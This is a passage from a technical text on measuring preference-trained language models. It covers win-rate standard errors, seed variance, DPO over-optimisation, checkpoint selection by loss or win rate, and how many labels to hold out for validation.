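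### Test prompts unlike those in use

The standard error measures how much the win rate would vary across test sets with the same mix of prompts. Suppose a new model wins 60 per cent of the time on factual questions and 45 per cent on creative writing. On a test that is 70 per cent factual questions and 30 per cent creative writing, its win rate is 55.5 per cent. If users' requests are 30 per cent factual questions and 70 per cent creative writing, its win rate on them is only 49.5 per cent. Adding more test prompts in the same proportions would not reveal the difference.

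A developer who knows what users ask for can calculate a win rate for each kind of prompt and weight the win rates to match. This works only for the kinds the test contains, and each kind needs enough prompts. The win rate on the 250 creative writing prompts in Arena-Hard 2.0 has a standard error of 3.2 points. Taking the first 200 prompts of a benchmark, as *PLC-DPO* does, is riskier than drawing 200 at random, because the first 200 may omit whole kinds of prompt if the file is sorted by source.

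Results from two benchmarks can differ for this reason and because their judges have different instructions. In the *WorldPM* experiments, for example, the most useful amount of training data was far larger on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval. Adding prompts to either benchmark would not have shown which result applied to a particular product.

### Variation between training runs

Training the same model twice on the same data gives two different models if the random seed, which affects things such as the order of the training examples, differs. If a researcher compares two training methods using one run of each, the better result may therefore be due to the seed rather than the method. A developer choosing between two finished models can ignore this variation, because the test measures the models that users will get.

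*CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models reconstruct sequences of physical events, shows how much the variation between training runs can depend on the method. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model twice with each of two relatives of DPO. SimPO, which needs no reference model, scored 57.2 per cent both times. KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, scored 47.8 and 50.3 per cent. On the 200 questions with four events, KTO scored 35.0 and 41.5 per cent, a difference of 13 questions.

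Other measurements also vary:

- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report. At that ratio, even an unlimited test set would remove only a third of the total.
- In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after ordinary fine-tuning was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. This was the most extreme case, and some of the gap came from randomness in the responses.
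- *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared three seeds for each of five training sequences and found that DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed.

These studies used only two or three seeds per method, so they give only a rough estimate of the size of the variation.

If the standard deviation between runs is $\tau$ and each method gets $R$ runs, the variance of the measured difference between methods is roughly $2\tau^2/R + \mathrm{SE}^2$. KTO's two overall scores imply a $\tau$ of about 1.8 points. With $\tau = 2$, one run per method and 805 test prompts, the typical error is 3.3 points. Using 5,000 prompts lowers it only to 2.9, while training five times with each method and keeping the 805 prompts lowers it to about 2.2.

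Pairing scores by seed also helps. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model with five seeds and, for each one, subtracted the score before DPO from the score after it. The gains varied across seeds by much less than their average, which is good evidence that DPO caused the improvement. Comparing methods also requires tuning each one equally well. In the *LSC-DPO* experiments, ordinary DPO's length-corrected win rate fell from 19.2 to 10.4 per cent when the starting $\beta$ changed from 0.01 to 0.05. That 8.8-point drop is much larger than the 3.5 points by which the new method beat DPO at its best setting.

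## Early stopping and the size of the validation set

Developers save checkpoints during training, so a single run produces many models. The last checkpoint may not be the best, because of over-optimisation. To stop early or return to an earlier checkpoint, a developer needs a measure for comparing checkpoints and enough held-out prompts to make the comparison reliable.

### Loss, ranking accuracy and win rate

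Validation loss and ranking accuracy take very little compute to measure during DPO training. Validation loss is the DPO loss on held-out pairs, and ranking accuracy is the share of those pairs for which the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Both use existing responses, so a developer only has to compute their probabilities. A win rate takes more work because the developer has to generate new responses from every checkpoint and have a judge compare them.

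The best checkpoint can depend on which of the three measures is used. In an invented example, a policy can give three answers about why the sky is blue: a simple one, a technical one, and a wrong one that says the sky reflects the sea. Judges always prefer the simple answer to the technical one, and both to the wrong one. The only held-out pair has the simple answer as chosen and the technical one as rejected, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The win rate is measured against the starting policy, and two identical answers count as half a win.

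| Checkpoint | Simple | Technical | Wrong | DPO loss | Pair ranked correctly | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.69 | No | 50% |
| 1 | 35% | 38% | 27% | 0.66 | No | 60% |
| 2 | 30% | 15% | 55% | 0.63 | Yes | 47% |
| 3 | 10% | 1% | 89% | 0.55 | Yes | 27% |

The loss is lowest at checkpoint 3, which has the worst win rate. The loss depends only on how much the probability of the simple answer has risen relative to that of the technical one, so the policy can lower it by making the technical answer very unlikely. The probability taken from the technical answer can go to the wrong answer, which appears in no pair. Ranking accuracy is 100 per cent at both checkpoint 2 and checkpoint 3, so it can't be used to choose between them. Of the three measures, only the win rate is best at checkpoint 1.

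Loss and ranking accuracy disagree because the loss measures change from the reference policy, while the ranking also depends on where the reference policy started. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, worked out how low the loss on a pair must go before the ranking is right. Let $c$ be the logarithm of how many times more probable the rejected response is than the chosen one under the reference policy. The loss on the pair is then

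$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)} + c\right]\right).$$

The ranking is correct when the first term in the brackets is at least 0, so the loss on the pair has to fall to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ or below. In the example, $c$ is $\log 2$ and the threshold is 0.659, slightly below checkpoint 1's loss of 0.663. For long responses $c$ can easily be 20, which lowers the threshold to 0.13. The average loss can keep falling without any change in the rankings, because the policy widens its margin on pairs that it already ranks correctly. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, fewer than 10 per cent of the training pairs it had initially ranked wrongly were ranked correctly by the time the validation loss reached its minimum.

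Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, proved that a lower DPO loss doesn't always mean a higher win rate. One reason, as in the example, is that a fixed set of pairs doesn't cover everything the policy might write. The other is that DPO trains the policy to match the judges' preference probabilities rather than to win as often as possible, which would remain a problem even if the pairs always came fresh from the current policy.

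For example, suppose judges prefer answer A to answer B 60 per cent of the time, the starting policy gives each answer half the time, and $\beta$ is 1. The average loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the policy gives A 60 per cent of the time. If further training raises that share to 73 per cent, the loss climbs to 0.71, which is higher than at the start. But the win rate against the starting policy also rises, from 51.0 to 52.3 per cent, so a developer who stopped at the lowest loss would have stopped too soon.

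### How DPO over-optimises

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested how these measures behave when models are trained to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones to give a win rate. In the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with a weak KL penalty, most models reached their best win rate after a quarter of the first pass through the data and then got worse. Each run had only a few saved checkpoints, so the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later. For DPO, the win rate had little or no relation to the loss, or to the share of pairs for which $h_\theta$ was higher for the chosen response.

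Chen and colleagues saw a similar reversal in their 2.8-billion-parameter model, trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness data. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss was also still falling, so neither of these easy-to-compute measures showed that the win rate was getting worse.

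Those models are small and old by current standards, but the problem has persisted in larger ones. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained models with at least 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback for several passes. With DPO, every model's win rate against the initial model rose for the first few passes and then dropped sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher win rates tended to come with higher losses.

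Stopping training when the loss is lowest therefore seems to be too late in some runs and too early in others. The loss was still falling after the win rate had peaked in the runs by Chen and colleagues, but it probably reached its minimum too early in the runs by Barla and colleagues. A developer can't correct for this with a fixed rule such as "stop one pass after the minimum".

One could instead check whether $h_\theta(x,y_c)$ is positive, meaning that the chosen responses are more probable than under the reference policy. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for an agent that uses software tools, and found this sign more informative for choosing checkpoints than the margin or the accuracy. A negative value meant that training had made correct behaviour less likely.

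The Reddit experiments suggest that this isn't a general rule. Developers often train the reference policy on the chosen responses first, so these look much like its own output. For responses drawn from the reference policy, the average of $h_\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

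which is negative as soon as the policy changes at all. In those experiments the win rate at first improved while the chosen responses became less likely, and got worse only after their probability had fallen further. A small fall is therefore to be expected, and only held-out judgements can show how large a fall is too large.

Despite this evidence, some researchers choose checkpoints by pairwise measures. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) holds out 25 per cent of each data source and keeps the checkpoint that has raised the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one in the largest share of pairs. All three checkpoints in the blue-sky example would score 100 per cent on this measure.

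### Monitoring the win rate

Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate. Win rate can be monitored during training with *WinRateCallback*, a tool in Hugging Face's library for preference training. At each evaluation step, it generates the model's responses to held-out prompts, uses a judge model to compare them with the starting model's responses, and logs the win rate. Barla and colleagues therefore go too far when they reject early stopping altogether on the grounds that such monitoring is impossible.

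In the Google DeepMind study of active selection, Asghari and colleagues also used win rates to choose checkpoints. For their offline baseline, they saved a checkpoint every 160 updates, or about 20 over 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64. They kept the one with the best win rate on 1,000 held-out prompts and used another 1,000 prompts for the final result.

The main obstacle is the number of judgements required, since comparing 20 checkpoints on 1,000 prompts takes 20,000. Asghari and colleagues used a model as the judge and did not count its judgements towards the baseline's 200,000 labels. If people had made these judgements, choosing the baseline's checkpoint would have taken about as many labels as the exploration algorithm needed to match the baseline. In practice, developers can monitor a win rate throughout training only with an AI judge, whose biases affect the choice of checkpoint.

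Developers also have to decide whether to use the win rate to end training or only to choose among checkpoints afterwards. A patience rule ends training when the measure has not improved for a set number of checkpoints. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on classifiers for tabular data and images. When training ran to the end, choosing a checkpoint by the metric of interest often worked at least as well as choosing by validation loss. With a patience rule, using that metric could work worse than using the loss.

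Noise is a likely reason. Suppose four checkpoints in a row are equally good and their scores have independent errors. The first has a one in four chance of getting the highest score, and if it does, a patience of three ends training. If the model is instead improving by half a point per checkpoint, and each score has a standard error of 1.6 points, a false stop is only somewhat less likely. Saving checkpoints and choosing one after training avoids this but wastes some training.

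### How far luck inflates the best score

To see how much luck inflates the best of several validation scores, let $k$ checkpoints be equally good, and let each one's score have a normally distributed error $\varepsilon_i$ with standard error $s$. The expected value of the largest error is the optimism, the amount by which the best score overstates the truth on average. The proof of the limit on gold reward from a fixed number of comparisons also works here, with the $k$ errors in place of the rewards of the compared responses. It gives

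$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i\varepsilon_i\big] \le s\sqrt{2\log k}.$$

For 20 checkpoints the limit is $2.45s$. If the errors are independent, the exact value is $1.87s$, by numerical integration. With 1,000 prompts and a win rate near 50 per cent, $s$ is 1.6 points, so the best of 20 equally good checkpoints looks about 3 points better than it is. With 100 prompts, it looks about 9 points better.

| Equally good checkpoints | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
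|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 points | 1.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 3.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |

Increasing the number of saved checkpoints from 20 to 100 raises the optimism by only about a third. The number of prompts affects it much more.

These figures are close to a worst case, because checkpoints normally respond to the same prompts. If those prompts happen to suit the new policy, all the checkpoints' scores rise together, without changing which one ranks first. If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of $\rho$, only the part of the error they don't share affects the ranking. That part has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so the optimism shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the score of the best of 20 checkpoints is about 2.1 points too high on 1,000 prompts and 6.6 on 100. With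 $\rho = 0.8$, the figures are 1.3 and 4.2.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this kind of similarity for 66 image classifiers. Two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of images on average, compared with the 62 per cent expected if their mistakes were independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. They calculated that this similarity would let researchers test roughly four times as many models on the same images with the same risk of a misleading score. Checkpoints from one training run should be even more alike than classifiers of different designs, although random sampling of responses adds some noise that they don't share.

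The limit on the error for $k$ models grows only with $\sqrt{\log k}$ if the developer fixes the list of models in advance. Mania and colleagues also discuss the case where each result influences what the developer tries next, and there the error can grow with $\sqrt{k}$ in the worst case. This second case applies to a developer who spends weeks checking validation scores, adjusting $\beta$ and retraining. Image benchmarks have remained much more reliable after years of such use than the worst case would suggest, and Mania and colleagues offer similarity between models as one explanation.

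Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the optimism directly for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They took 75 completed training runs with between 10 and 31 checkpoints each. They split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half and then scored it on the other. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used for choosing but by only 0.05 on the other half, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck.

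The optimism in the best score depends on how similar the checkpoints are and how much their true quality differs, so a developer can't simply subtract it. The reported score therefore has to come from a separate test set, such as the second 1,000 prompts that Asghari and colleagues used. Barla and colleagues tracked win rates on AlpacaEval and reported each method's win rate at its best epoch on the same benchmark, so their figures are probably somewhat too high. Their comparison between methods should be less affected, because every method had the same advantage.

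### When a larger validation set leads to a better choice

Optimism distorts the reported score but doesn't necessarily harm the model. If all 20 checkpoints are equally good, any of them is a fine choice. A small validation set harms the model only when it leads the developer to keep a worse checkpoint.

Suppose one checkpoint has a true win rate of 60 per cent and another has 57 per cent, and their errors on shared prompts have a correlation of 0.5. With 100 prompts, the worse checkpoint scores higher about 27 per cent of the time. With 1,000 prompts, this falls to about 3 per cent. If the worse checkpoint's true win rate has dropped to 50 per cent, it scores higher only about 2 per cent of the time with 100 prompts. A hundred prompts are therefore enough to avoid a badly over-optimised checkpoint, but telling neighbouring checkpoints apart takes a thousand or more.

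Chang and colleagues measured the benefit of larger validation sets by changing only the number of validation questions and keeping the checkpoints and test questions fixed. The table shows the test accuracy of the checkpoint chosen by validation accuracy, with 95 per cent intervals.

| Training data | Increase in validation questions | Gain from the increase | Lead over the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
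| Mathematics | 32 to about 310 | 0.32 points | 0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) |
| Commonsense questions | 32 to 1,024 | 0.87 points | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Grade-school mathematics, larger validation set | 32 to 1,024 | 0.40 points | 0.35 (−0.36 to 1.34) |

More validation questions led to better checkpoint choices in all three cases, but even the largest sets did not clearly improve on keeping the last checkpoint. Choosing by validation loss gave checkpoints 0.70 points below the last one in the first row and 0.96 points below it in the second.

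These results may understate the value of a validation set in preference training. In supervised fine-tuning, the final checkpoint was about as good as any that the developer could reliably identify, so selecting a checkpoint helped little. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helps much more when a DPO run's win rate has dropped sharply by the end, and a drop that large is also easier to detect. The study gives a reason to include the final checkpoint as a baseline, since a selection rule that beats validation loss may still do no better than always using the final checkpoint.

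### Dividing 10,000 labels

Labeling validation prompts often costs more than collecting them, and every labeled pair held out is one fewer for training. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017) note in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* that a small validation set can lead to stopping at the wrong time, while a large one leaves the model less information to learn from.

For a reward model the trade-off can be put into numbers. The *WebGPT* experiments gained about 1.8 points of accuracy per doubling of the comparisons. If a developer with 10,000 labelled pairs moves $v$ of them to validation, the expected loss of accuracy is

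$$1.8\,\log_2\!\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}000-v}.$$

For $v = 1{,}000$ this is about 0.3 points. In return, the developer can measure an accuracy of 70 per cent with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/1{,}000}$, or 1.4 points, compared with 4.6 points on 100 pairs.

These two numbers are hard to compare, because the lost accuracy is a definite cost while the standard error matters only through the decisions that depend on it. A worked case makes them comparable. Suppose the developer uses the validation pairs to choose among ten settings, such as learning rates, whose true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of $\tau = 1$ point. Let $s'$ be the standard deviation of the errors that the settings don't share. The best of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s'^2)$ of that lead is real. The expected gain in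 true accuracy is therefore

$$1.54\,\sqrt{\tau^2+s'^2}\times\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s'^2} = \frac{1.54\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s'^2}}.$$

The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of different settings.

| Pairs held out | Standard error | Accuracy lost in training | Accuracy gained by choosing | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
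| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 0.27 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 point | 0.58 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 1.80 | 1.40 | −0.40 |

Holding out about a tenth of the labels is best here, but anything between 500 and 2,000 gives nearly the same result. If the ten settings hardly differed, a smaller validation set would be better. Bai and colleagues' formula implies a gain of one point per doubling of the training data. At that rate, labels add less accuracy in training, so holding out more of them would reduce accuracy less. After choosing the settings, the developer can retrain on all 10,000 pairs and recover most of the lost accuracy, though the best stopping point may then change.

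The developer should hold out whole prompts, so that no prompt has pairs in both the training and validation sets. If each prompt has several pairs, the standard errors in the table are too small.

Held-out pairs can validate a reward model but can't measure a policy's win rate, because their responses came from other models or from an earlier version of the policy. A win rate requires judgements on what the policy writes now, so a developer can reuse the prompts but not the labels. With 1,000 human labels, a developer could give each of 20 checkpoints only 50 comparisons, with a standard error of 7 points. It makes more sense to narrow the 20 down to two with an AI judge and have people compare those two directly on 1,000 prompts. If the judge has a systematic bias, for example towards length, the two finalists should come from different stages of training.

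### Stopping without labels

A developer who has no labels can still use the agreement between checkpoints on questions with a definite final answer. Chang and colleagues tested a rule of this kind:

1. Every saved checkpoint answers the same held-out questions.
2. The most common answer to each question becomes its pseudo-label.
3. The developer keeps the checkpoint that matches the pseudo-labels most often.

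In the mathematics runs, selecting checkpoints by this agreement rule scored 0.85 points higher than selecting them by validation loss. Selecting by known answers scored 0.71 points higher than validation loss, so labels brought no measurable advantage over the agreement rule. The agreement rule also beat the final checkpoint by 0.15 points, which could be chance.

The rule has the same weakness as training on majority votes. If most checkpoints give the same wrong answer, it favours the ones that share the mistake. If a run collapses a third of the way through, two-thirds of its checkpoints are collapsed, and they will outvote the good ones if their answers match. The supervised runs in the study did not collapse like this.

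KL divergence works for any kind of response, including those without a final answer. A developer can estimate it from the policy's responses to unlabelled prompts and stop when it reaches a limit. In the Reddit experiments, the win rate followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, $d\,(a - b\log d)$ with $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

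$$a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{KL}^{*} = e^{2(a/b-1)}.$$

If $a/b = 2$, the best divergence is about 7.4. This value is sensitive to errors in the ratio, since a developer who estimated it at 2.2 would keep training to a divergence of 11. But that developer would lose only about 2 per cent of the gain, because the curve is flat near its peak. Stopping near the best divergence is therefore good enough, provided that the curve is accurate.

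The hard part is finding $a$ and $b$, which requires win rates from at least one earlier run. The values may not carry over to a different model or method. In the Reddit experiments, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher divergences than the larger models under the same settings and over-optimised almost at once. A quadratic curve in $d$ also fitted about as well, and it would put the peak in a slightly different place. A KL limit is most useful when a developer runs the same recipe repeatedly, because they can measure the curve once with a judge and reuse it.

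Mahsereci and colleagues proposed a rule that uses only the training data. Each training example implies a slightly different update to the model's parameters, and the spread of these updates shows how much their average would vary with a different sample of data. The rule stops training when the average update is no larger than that variation alone would produce. They tested it on small classifiers and regression problems. It could suit a reward model, where the danger is overfitting, but it offers little protection for a policy trained with DPO, because the win rate can fall while the loss on new pairs is still improving and the updates still reflect more than noise.

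Changing the training method can also make the stopping point matter less. Barla and colleagues split the preference data into two or three parts, train a DPO policy on each and combine the policies so that a response is likely only if every policy gives it a reasonable probability. The win rate then rose and levelled off instead of falling. Splitting the data into more parts lowered performance for two of the models, since each policy had less data to learn from. Asghari and colleagues found that their $\epsilon$ term, which keeps online training from collapsing, gave better results than returning to a checkpoint from before the collapse or lowering the learning rate.

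A small labelled sample can catch the most damaging failures. In the Reddit experiments, runs with a weak KL penalty often performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass, so it is useful to compare a checkpoint from about that point with the final one. If people compare the two on 100 prompts, the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true preference of 64 per cent or more for the earlier checkpoint. A result near 50 per cent would not rule out a smaller decline.
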